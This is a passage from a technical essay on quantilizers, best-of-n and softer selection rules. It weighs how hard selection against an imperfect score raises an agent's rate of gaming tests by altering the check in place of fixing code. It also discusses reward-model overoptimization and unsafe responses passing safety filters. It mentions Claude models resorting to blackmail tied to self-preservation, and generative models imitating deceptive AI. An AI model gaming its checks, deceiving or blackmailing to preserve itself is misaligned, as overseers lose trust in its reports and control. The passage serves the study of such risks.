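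The true divergence can also plateau before a rare exploit starts to appear. In another of their examples, four ordinary outputs are equally likely, and a fifth, which has the highest score, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each draw. The divergence soon levels off near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because best-of-n almost always finds the best ordinary output. It rises again only at around 10,000 candidates, when the fifth output starts to appear, and approaches 9.2 nats as more are added. A designer who saw the plateau might conclude that adding candidates was harmless.

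### The rules compared

Suppose the harness in the running example breaks every tie in test counts by a further criterion, such as length. The share of each kind of patch stays the same, and the formula then gives the divergence almost exactly. The quantilizers with *q* = 0.4, 0.18 and 0.0198 have the same mean percentile as the best of 4, 10 and 100 patches, respectively.

| Rule | Largest ratio | Mean score percentile | KL (nats) | Alters the check | Fixes the code |
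|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 7.8% | 86.9% |
| *q* = 0.4 | 2.5 | 80.0% | 0.92 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| *q* = 0.18 | 5.5 | 90.9% | 1.70 | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 95.0% | 2.30 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| *q* = 0.0198 | 50.5 | 99.0% | 3.92 | 100% | 0% |

Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer can each make an action at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and they select gaming actions at nearly the same rate. The quantilizer has a higher mean percentile because it makes every action above the cutoff 10 times as likely, while best-of-10 reaches that factor only at the very top.

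The comparison changes when the two rules are matched on mean percentile. A *q*-quantilizer has a mean percentile of 1 − *q*/2 and best-of-n has one of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the matching quantilizer has *q* = 2/(*n* + 1), or 0.18 for *n* = 10. This quantilizer alters the check 11% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the best of 10, yet its KL divergence is higher, at 1.70 nats against 1.40. A designer would choose best-of-n to minimize the divergence but the quantilizer to minimize the largest ratio. The quantilizer is safer here because the gamed patches are at the top of the ranking, where best-of-n applies its largest ratios.

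Even the ordering by divergence depends on the tie-breaker. Without it, the divergence is 0.80 nats for the best of 10 and 0.70 nats for the matching quantilizer. This reverses their order, although the rate of gaming under each rule is unchanged.

The quantilizer loses its advantage under very hard selection. The best of 100 still fixes the code 13.3% of the time, while the matching quantilizer always alters the check. The two rules do equally well at about 80 candidates, where both alter the check four times in five. With that many candidates, the designer's mistake is selecting so hard, and switching rules won't fix it.

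### What best-of-n is optimal for

Researchers often judge a selection rule by its win rate, the probability that the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half. For best-of-n without ties, the win rate is *n*/(*n* + 1), because the *n* candidates and the fresh draw are all equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh draw wins with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Beirami and colleagues proved that ties can only lower this figure.

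*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n has essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. With *n* = 10, its win rate is 90.91% and its divergence is 1.40 nats. No rule with that divergence can have a win rate above 90.95%, and a quantilizer with that divergence (*q* = 0.25) has a win rate of only 87.7%. Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n has a better trade-off than rewind-and-repeat.

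The result of Sessa and colleagues helps explain why best-of-*n* does so well. Best-of-*n* is the exact solution to a common training problem, in which a model maximizes a reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence. Here the reward is the logarithm of the output's percentile, and the penalty's weight is 1/(*n* − 1). Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1. The reward therefore mostly favors avoiding bad outputs, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the raw scores are. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make best-of-*n* more robust to gaming. They help when an exploit's score is extremely high, because no output can rank higher than first, but they don't help with the altered check, which outranks every real fix by a single test.

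The win rate in these results uses the proxy score, so an altered check counts as a win. The results therefore don't show that best-of-n is the best rule for true value. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n can have a win rate of *n*/(*n* + 1) while its shortfall in true reward grows with the square root of *n*.

Sriraman and Block instead use a win rate based on true value. They measure the score's error rate as how often the score and true value rank two base-policy outputs differently. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound on its shortfall has two terms. The first falls with *n*, because more candidates are more likely to include a good one, and the second grows roughly as *n* times the error rate. For the quantilizer, the second term grows with *M* instead of *n*, so drawing more candidates does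 no harm.

But a win rate of either kind ignores the size of a loss. An agent that writes a slightly better patch 99 times and erases the project once has a win rate of 99%. Win rates are better suited to chatbots, whose worst reply is usually just a poor one, than to agents that can delete files. Taylor's guarantee concerns average cost, which counts a rare disaster in proportion to its size.

### What a small divergence does not promise

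In the earlier three-output example, Wahi found that a small shift raised the score's average overestimate while a much larger one lowered it. The rest of the paper generalizes this by comparing training, selection and prompt changes by the set of policies each can reach. The greatest divergence within a set gives, at best, an upper limit on how much the score can overestimate. To rank two methods by their worst case, a designer would need to know that one set contains the other. For example, the set of best-of-n policies with up to 100 candidates contains the set with up to 10, so its worst overestimate is at least as large. With a prompt change and a selection rule, usually neither set contains the other, so comparing their divergences doesn't show which method is safer.

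Wahi's five-output example shows that a smaller divergence from the base policy can do more harm than a larger one. With the first of its two scores, average true value peaks at eight candidates, where the divergence is 1.11 nats. The second score overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time. With that score, ten candidates are enough to bring average true value below 0.001, at a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The divergence is small because the worthless output was already so common that selection had to change the policy little to produce it almost every time.

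Scores with extreme errors create another problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when a score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, some policies trained with a KL penalty can achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores with no more true value than the base model. For example, suppose an action that the base policy produces once in a million draws has a mistaken score of ten million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10,000 to the average score but, as noted earlier, very little to the divergence, so the penalty is too small to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, where the penalty works much better, but they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy tails.

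Wachi and colleagues use a measure that lies between the other two, the average probability ratio after selection. If this average is *C* and the base rate of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter is κ, then selection changes that rate by at most √[(*C* − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)]. For the 0.1-quantilizer, *C* is 10. With a base rate of 2% and no filter, the formula limits the rate of unsafe outputs to 44%, while the limit on the largest ratio keeps it to 20%. For rare harms, the largest ratio is therefore more useful when a designer knows it.

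Both limits apply only to what selection adds. Wachi and colleagues distinguish contamination, the unsafe outputs that get past the filter, from amplification, the extra probability that ranking gives them. Without any selection, the agent in the running example still alters the check 2% of the time.

### The bits objection

Some critics think a quantilizer is only a handicapped optimizer. In *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a November 2021 LessWrong post, itaibn0 argues that a *q*-quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/*q*) bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

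The argument runs in both directions. If random strategies tend to be short, each has a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ of matching the best strategy that fits into *b* bits, so a quantilizer that keeps only the top 2⁻ᵇ of random strategies does at least as well. Conversely, an optimizer can refer to a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies. Roughly the first 2ᵇ entries very likely include one from the top 2⁻ᵇ, and the optimizer needs only about *b* bits to give its position. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found it an unsatisfactory way to control the AI, so itaibn0 counted quantilizers as a failure too.

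In best-of-n, the selector contributes only the choice of a candidate, however intelligent it is. That choice carries 3.3 bits of information with ten candidates and 6.6 bits with a hundred.

The natural reply is that the method is meant to have this limit. The base distribution matters more than the number of bits of selection. If it consists of random motor commands to a robot, almost every candidate is useless. Getting the robot to make coffee would then require an extremely small *q*, which gives the optimizer enough bits to specify nearly anything, including something terrible. Suppose instead that the candidates imitate people who operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time. Two bits, or *q* = 0.25, are then enough to make the robot succeed nearly every time, but not enough to specify an elaborate plan that none of those people would attempt. If the base policy would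 produce such a plan once in 2⁵⁰ draws, choosing among ten candidates keeps its probability below one in a hundred trillion.

So the equivalence is sound for random strategies, but it doesn't show that quantilizing a trusted distribution is useless. MIRI's case for the method always depended on a distribution under which dangerous strategies are bizarre. The objection does show that a small number of bits guarantees little without that condition. An agent that picks the best of ten actions at every turn uses about 3.3 bits each time, or 166 bits over 50 turns. Even a single choice can lead to harm when the harmful action is already fairly common. If the base policy alters the check 2% of the time, a quantilizer needs only 5.6 bits to alter it every time.

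## Why more candidates can lower true value, and the milder rules

In the running example, best-of-n works best with five candidates, submitting a real fix 87.8% of the time. Each additional candidate lowers that rate, which is only 13.3% with 100 candidates. Researchers have worked out when such a peak occurs and how far true value can fall beyond it, and they have proposed several milder rules. Most of their experiments use single responses, such as answers to maths problems, rather than an agent's actions.

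### The winner's curse

In an auction for something of uncertain worth, such as an oil field, the highest bidder has usually overestimated its value and so pays too much. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-n. The top candidate's score is probably highest partly because of an error in its favour, and that error tends to grow with the number of candidates. If all candidates are equally good and the score's errors follow a normal distribution, the top score is too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations with ten candidates and 2.5 with 100.

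Overestimates alone don't make extra candidates harmful, though. Suppose true value also follows a normal distribution, with the same spread as the errors and independently of them. The highest-scoring of ten responses is then, on average, 1.1 standard deviations better than an average response, and the highest-scoring of 100 is 1.8 better. The score exaggerates both improvements by a factor of two, but each extra candidate still raises the expected true value. True value falls only if the highest scores go mainly to bad candidates, as they do when an altered check passes all ten tests.

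### When true value rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented the fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one fixed reward model as the "gold" standard of true value, trained other reward models on its preference labels, and optimized against those models. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then declined. Many later experiments copy this design because it lets researchers measure "true" value as often as they like.

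Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as *n* increases, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem assumes that candidates are independent draws, that no two responses have the same score, and that true value is bounded. It also requires each increase in *n* to shift probability steadily towards higher-scoring responses, which best-of-n does.

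The paper states this for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose true value is 1 for responses between the 30th and 50th percentiles of the proxy score, 1 again above the 95th, and 0 elsewhere. Average true value is then 0.250 for a single draw and 0.258, 0.241, 0.240 and 0.255 for the best of two, three, four and five. It rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n the conclusion does hold if true value itself turns at most once along the ranking from lowest score to highest. There are then four possible regimes:

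- If true value rises all the way up the ranking, more candidates always help.
- If it rises and then falls, more candidates help up to some number and then do harm, which the paper calls reward hacking.
- If it falls and then rises, more candidates can do harm at first and help later. The paper's name for this is "reward grokking".
- If it falls all the way, every extra candidate does harm.

The paper distinguishes the regimes by whether true value rises or falls at the two ends of the ranking. The position of the peak also matters. If the peak is at the 10th percentile, even a second candidate lowers true value.

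The running example belongs to the second regime because broken patches rank at the bottom, real fixes in the middle and altered checks at the top. Khalaf and colleagues use a smoother example, in which a response at percentile *u* has a true value proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), scaled to a maximum of 1. True value peaks at about the 92nd percentile. The average true value under best-of-n is proportional to *n*/[(*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)], which gives the following results.

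| Candidates | Mean score percentile | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 92.3% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.03 |

### How large the loss can be

The theorem gives the shape of the curve but not how far true value falls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for almost any *n* there is some task on which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by about ε√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the score and true value, measured on responses from the base policy. A hundred times as many candidates can therefore mean ten times the loss.

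The square root comes from concentrating the whole error in one rare response. Suppose ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score could be exactly right for every response except one that appears in 1% of draws and is overrated by 0.5, because 1% of 0.5² equals 0.05². Such a score looks almost perfect on typical responses, as in the constructed case of Wachi and colleagues. But if the overrated response has the top score, the best of 100 selects it 63% of the time. With fewer candidates it appears less often, so the damage is smaller.

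The upper bound on the loss has two parts. One is proportional to *C*/*n*, where *C* is the average probability ratio of the policy that the designer hopes to match. *C* is large when good responses are rare. The other part grows as ε√*n*, where ε is the score's error. Ignoring logarithms again, the bound is smallest when *n* is proportional to (*C*/ε)^(2/3), so a score with an eighth of the error would justify about four times as many candidates. Even with this choice of *n*, the worst-case loss shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible algorithm achieves a loss proportional to ε. Best-of-n matches that rate if the largest probability ratio is modest, and not only the average.

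These are worst cases, and a particular score may behave much better. But ε is a single average, so it doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated at the top of the ranking.

### Softening the choice

The simplest way to select less hard is to make the choice among the candidates partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule with one extra setting, a temperature *T*:

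1. Draw *n* candidates from the base policy and score each one.
2. Give each candidate the weight e^(score/*T*).
3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

This rule is best-of-n at a temperature near 0. At a very high temperature, it picks a candidate at random, which is the same as sampling once from the base policy.

In the running example, suppose the temperature *T* is one test, so that each additional test passed multiplies a patch's weight by e, or about 2.7. With 100 candidates, the agent alters the check about 9% of the time and fixes the code 87% of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-100 alters the check 86.7% of the time. Lowering *T* to half a test weakens this protection, raising the rate of altered checks above 20%.

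The soft rule also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose an agent adds ten trivial tests to the suite, so that its altered check passes 20. That patch now has about 60,000 times the weight of a real fix, and the agent selects it whenever it appears among the candidates, as under best-of-n. The extra tests would not affect quantilizing, because the patch was already at the top of the ranking. A designer can protect the soft rule by replacing each score with its percentile, as Khalaf and colleagues do.

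When scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n also caps the probability ratio at a value that doesn't grow with *n*. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) proved in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the method's KL divergence from the base policy is at most the logarithm of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)e^(−1/*T*)]. This fraction is the largest possible probability ratio, reached when a candidate scores 1 and its rivals all score 0. It stays below e^(1/*T*) however large *n* becomes, so a temperature of 0.43 caps the ratio at about 10, as a 0.1-quantilizer does.

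As *n* grows, the rule approaches a fixed distribution, which multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/*T*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base distribution has a higher average score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the KL divergence between the rule's distribution and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. About 200 candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats at a temperature of 0.43, but the same guarantee would require hundreds of thousands at a temperature of 0.1.

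*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses this fixed target to explain what goes wrong with best-of-n. If scores are roughly normal, best-of-n resembles sampling from the same kind of distribution at a temperature that falls as *n* rises. By the paper's formula, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 cuts the temperature by more than half. Extra computation therefore makes best-of-n favor high scores more strongly, whereas at a fixed temperature it only improves the approximation to the target.

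The paper's own method, QAlign, keeps the temperature fixed. It starts with one response, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts the new version if the score is higher and the length is the same, and sometimes accepts it if the score is lower. After many rounds, it takes a majority vote over the collected answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and a scorer trained for the task, QAlign raised accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K by 35% relative to a single response, and accuracy didn't decline with more computation. Part of that gain may come from the voting rather than the softer selection.

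Another variant, Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many candidates and takes the best. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. But its largest probability ratio is μ + 1, the average number of candidates, so it is no milder than ordinary best-of-n with the same average number. In the running example with an average of four candidates, it alters the check 7.7% of the time, against 7.8% for the best of exactly four. It also submits twice as many broken patches as best-of-four, because it sometimes draws only one candidate.

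Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, generated up to 256 replies to each prompt, and another language model's judgments served as the true value. Ordinary best-of-n worked well with ArmoRM, a strong scorer. With Beaver, a weaker scorer, harmlessness declined at large *n*, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. These differences were small, a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1.

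Their theory gives a reason for the pattern. Best-of-n's bound on the loss depends on the score's worst error on any response. The soft rule's bound depends on an error that gets closer to the average error as the temperature rises, but a higher temperature also adds a loss for failing to pick the best candidate. If the score is perfect, only that added loss remains in the soft rule's bound, so best-of-n has the better bound.

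### Adding a threshold

Huang and colleagues designed a rule that approaches the ideal rate of loss. It maximizes the average score minus a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This divergence equals half of *C* − 1, where *C* is now the average ratio of the selected distribution's probabilities to the base policy's. Wachi and colleagues also use this measure.

1. Draw *n* candidates and score them.
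2. Find a threshold λ for which the weights (score − λ)/β average 1 over the candidates, counting a weight as 0 if the score is below λ.
3. Go through a second batch of candidates one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw.

Like a quantilizer, this rule rejects every response below a cutoff. A quantilizer treats all the responses above the cutoff alike, whereas this rule gives them weight that increases linearly with their score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the base policy. This limit doesn't depend on *n*, so adding candidates only makes the approximation more accurate.

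The next table applies each rule to the running example, using a setting at or near the best for the given form. For the chi-squared rule, the score is the number of tests passed divided by ten.

| Rule | Alters the check | Fixes the code | Patch that does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 9.6% | 87.8% | 2.5% |
| Best-of-Poisson, six candidates on average | 11.3% | 85.1% | 3.6% |
| Soft best-of-100, *T* = 1 test | 9% | 87% | 4% |
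| Chi-squared rule, β = 0.15 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.52 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0% |

The two rules with a threshold do best because they can exclude all the broken patches without strongly favouring the altered checks. The wide gap between six passes and nine helps them here, and they would have less of an advantage with a score that lacked such a gap. A bad setting also makes the chi-squared rule perform badly. With β = 0.01, it picks an altered check 23% of the time.

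Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-n on several question-answering benchmarks, with up to 8,192 candidates per question. The following results show the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model on GSM8K, with a margin of error of about one point.

| Scorer | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
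| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-n did worse than no selection, and the chi-squared rule prevented the loss. With the two strongest scorers, there was no clear difference. The comparison also favours the chi-squared rule, because the researchers chose its best β but didn't tune *n* for best-of-n. But they suspect that the benchmarks understate the rule's advantage, because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

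### Correcting the score instead

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the chi-squared rule is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including those that are unusual because they are good. Their alternative, called caution, changes the score but still picks the candidate with the highest score.

Caution trains a small second network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes on the way to its score. The training uses only ordinary responses from the base policy, so the predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of response but tend to be poor for unfamiliar ones. Caution uses the size of the prediction error as a measure of how little the score can be trusted, and subtracts a multiple of it from the score before ranking the candidates. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus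 for exploring situations it predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST scorer on up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has other reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
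|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement, but this compares caution's peak with the plain score's result at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the improvement is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

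On the other two benchmarks, picking the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. That is good evidence that familiarity is informative, but it also shows how bad the reward model was on those tasks. A better reward model might benefit less from the correction.

In one of the paper's examples, the scorer ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format for the final number. The researchers describe the penalty as favouring responses that follow the format, so some of the gain may come from this rather than from recognising exploits. The predictor also has to be imperfect. A full-sized version reproduced the features more accurately than the lightweight ones but gave lower accuracy, probably because it predicted unusual responses well too.

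If caution detects a top-scoring exploit, it can make that exploit rarer than under the base policy, which a quantilizer's cap on probability never does. But caution has no guarantee comparable to the quantilizer's for exploits it misses. The agent still takes the top candidate, so an exploit that looks ordinary can become up to *n* times as likely. In the running example, 2% of the predictor's training data would be altered checks, and the predictor might learn to treat them as familiar. The paper proves that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, where true value is a linear function of a response's features, but only under strong assumptions about the score and the predictor.

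### Selecting behind a safety filter

In the constructed case described earlier, a reward model's ranking favoured unsafe responses that a safety filter had missed. Wachi and colleagues also looked for this effect in real models. They used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 responses to each of 714 prompts that asked for harmful content. They filtered the responses with the safety model Llama Guard 3, ranked those that passed with the Beaver scorer, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to determine which were actually unsafe.

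The share of unsafe responses among those that passed the filter rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. An unsafe response could be chosen either because no safe candidate passed the filter or because an unsafe candidate outranked every safe one. At 256 candidates, the first case accounted for 1.6 percentage points and the second for 11.7, so the increase came from the ranking rather than from a shortage of safe responses.

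The researchers then replaced Beaver with another scorer, Skywork, and kept the same candidates, filter and safety labels. The unsafe share now fell as candidates were added, to 6.8% at 256, whereas it had risen with Beaver. The difference came from the scorer, even though neither scorer was the safety filter and the filter made the same mistakes in both cases.

Wachi and colleagues also applied the chi-squared rule after the filter. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice among the accepted responses. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% when taking the top candidate. A mild rule limits how much selection can change the outcome, so it also reduces the improvement when the ranking happens to favour safe responses.

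### How mild to be

Each of these methods has a setting that controls its strength, and the right value depends on properties of the score that are hard to measure. The last column of the table gives the largest probability ratio, assuming scores between 0 and 1.

| Method | Setting | What the designer needs to know | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Number of candidates | The number at which true value peaks | *n* |
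| Best-of-Poisson | Average number of candidates | The average at which true value peaks | μ + 1 |
| Soft best-of-n | Temperature | How far high scores can be trusted | e^(1/*T*) |
| Chi-squared rule | Penalty weight β | The score's mean squared error, and how rare good responses are | 1 + 1/β |
| Caution | Size of the deduction | What typical responses look like, and how far to trust the score | *n* |
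| Quantilizer | Fraction *q* | The average hidden cost or score error under the trusted distribution | 1/*q* |

The most direct approach is to measure true value on a sample. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge too expensive to use on every candidate. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles and calculates where average true value stops rising. For best-of-n, a small increase in *n* makes responses above the percentile e^(−1/*n*) more likely to be selected and those below it less likely. At *n* = 5, this is the 82nd percentile. At the best *n*, the true value gained from selecting responses above that percentile more often equals the true value lost from selecting those below it less often. In the running example, the calculation gives 5.03, which rounds to five.

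In one of their experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some cases with errors in a quarter of the labels. Where true value rose and then fell, an ordinary search over settings found a good stopping point. Some of the small reward models were misleading from the start, and the best setting for those was no selection at all.

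Another experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy score and true value among the highest-scoring ones. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature did about 10% better than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. Best-of-n was not tuned in this comparison, and choosing a smaller *n* would probably remove some of the gap.

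Rare exploits make such tuning unreliable. If a designer labels 100 patches in the running example, there is a 13% chance that none is an altered check. The data would then show no peak, and the designer would conclude that more candidates always help. A number of candidates tuned on one group of tasks can also be wrong for another. If altered checks made up 8% of the proposals and broken patches 42%, the best number would be three. If altered checks made up 44%, the cheating rate Vaid measured after adding one sentence to the instructions, the best number would be one. Huang and colleagues make the same point about individual prompts, for which the turning point may be impossible to know.

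The researcher Jeremy Gillen has proposed setting *q* from a bound on the score's error. The designer compares the score with true value on a validation sample from the trusted distribution to get an upper limit *k* on the score's average error. By Taylor's argument, the average error after quantilizing is at most *k*/*q*. The designer can then choose the *q* with the highest guaranteed true value, which is the average score after quantilizing minus *k*/*q*. As the score becomes more reliable, *k* shrinks and the designer can use a smaller *q*, which limits the agent to a smaller top-scoring fraction of actions.

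If the score in the running example is the number of tests passed divided by ten, this method recommends no selection. The average error is 0.358, mostly because a broken patch scores 0.6 and is worth nothing. But the designer can use the validation sample to put the scores on a better scale, say 0 for six passes, 0.95 for nine and 1 for ten. This doesn't change the ranking, so every quantilizer behaves as before. The average error drops to 0.045, and the best guarantee is now a true value of at least 0.87, at *q* = 0.52. The agent actually achieves 0.96. Any estimate of the error between 0.001 and 0.495 would lead to the same *q* because real fixes and broken patches now have such different scores, though few scores used in practice separate good work from bad this clearly.

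Gillen's full version represents uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible measures of true value and looks for the policy with the best worst case. That policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also cuts off the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are least certain. That would remove the altered checks as well as the broken patches. So far Gillen has calculated such policies only for toy problems with a few dozen options, and the method needs a very reliable score before it permits strong selection. Designers might be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their agent noticeably less capable.

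The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the validation sample. An exploit that never occurs in that distribution adds nothing to the measured error, and quantilizing over that distribution never selects it. But if the model that later proposes actions produces the exploit, the measured error no longer limits the harm.

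## Whether a language model's proposals can be trusted

Quantilizing limits how much selection can increase harm, but it doesn't make the model's original proposals any safer. If a model's proposals cause serious damage 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer over those proposals may cause it up to 10% of the time. Safety therefore depends on the base policy, for which developers can choose among several kinds of language model.

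### What the guarantee needs

The designer has to know that *k*, the limit on the average hidden cost of a proposal, is small. The model doesn't need good intentions, and it can make some dangerous proposals if they are rare enough. Good proposals also have to be common enough for mild selection to find them. If an agent's model always proposes doing nothing, *k* is very low, but the selector has no bug fix to choose.

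If the deployed agent makes some actions up to *R* times as likely as they were when someone measured *k*, best-of-*n* guarantees only that the average hidden cost is at most *n*·*R*·*k*. In Vaid's experiment, one added sentence made *R* at least 6.3. With four candidates, the limit would then be at least 25 times the measured rate of 7%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing.

### A model that imitates people

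The case for trusting a language model's proposals is based on pretraining, the first stage of building the model. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. If the prompt describes a competent engineer fixing a bug, the most likely continuations are what such an engineer would write. This resembles MIRI's own example of a trusted distribution, which also imitates people.

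People seem to game tests rarely. METR pays people to attempt the tasks it gives to agents, and the people have a financial incentive to score as high as possible. METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way models do. People had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do that.

But besides the work of conscientious employees, a body of text contains malware, bragging about scams, and a lot of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. When Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had resorted to blackmail, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says that newer models no longer behave this way. A pretrained model continuing the transcript of an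 AI agent may imitate the AI in those stories instead of a careful engineer.

Pretrained models are also poor agents, and because they rarely succeed, they are less safe than their low rate of gaming tests suggests. In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model fixes a bug once in 1,000 attempts and games the tests once in 10,000. The harness needs 693 candidates for an even chance of including a real fix, and there is then a 6.7% chance that at least one of them games the tests. An agent with more training, which fixes the bug in half of its attempts and games the tests in 2%, has the same chance of a real fix with a single candidate. It games the tests 200 times as often per attempt but less often per bug fixed.

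### Jermyn's objection

The researcher Adam Jermyn turned this tension into a general argument against quantilizing generative models, which produce outputs resembling their training data. Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution explicitly, so Jermyn considers a language model prompted to describe how a good person would attempt the task. There is some risk even in a single sample, because the prompt also fits people who only think they are good. The risk grows as the designer asks for more:

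1. With one sample, the agent performs like a randomly chosen good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.
2. The designer can change the prompt to describe an unusually capable person. That improves performance, but such a person can also do more damage, for example by inventing a beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics easier.
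3. The designer can draw many samples and keep the best. The winner may imitate a biologist more capable than any now alive, or an existing one having the best idea of their life. It may also imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

Jermyn tentatively concludes that quantilizing doesn't make generative models much more useful for safety. Whatever makes the output more powerful also moves it away from the ordinary actions that made the distribution trustworthy.

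The second step shows that a prompt can select as hard as a large batch of candidates. If the model treats a description *E* as information about the author, then by the definition of conditional probability

P(*a* | *E*) = P(*a* and *E*)/P(*E*) ≤ P(*a*)/P(*E*).

A description that fits one author in 1,000 can therefore make an action up to 1,000 times as likely before the harness compares any candidates.

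A commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. Quantilizing is supposed to be safer than simply maximizing a score when the model's distribution is safe and light filtering is enough to succeed. It isn't supposed to make the generative model itself safer.

The reply is right about what the theorem offers, and it works well for tasks like fixing bugs, which people do every day. For tasks that people almost never accomplish, Jermyn's concern remains. How serious it is depends on how often the model produces brilliant, honest solutions and how often it produces deceptive imitations that score equally well, and both frequencies are unknown. If honest solutions appear once in a million samples and deceptive imitations once in a billion, selecting hard enough to get one or the other gives a deceptive imitation about once in a thousand times. If the two are equally common, it gives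 one half the time. The discussion also raised the more basic worry that the training distribution may not be safe in the first place.

### What further training changes

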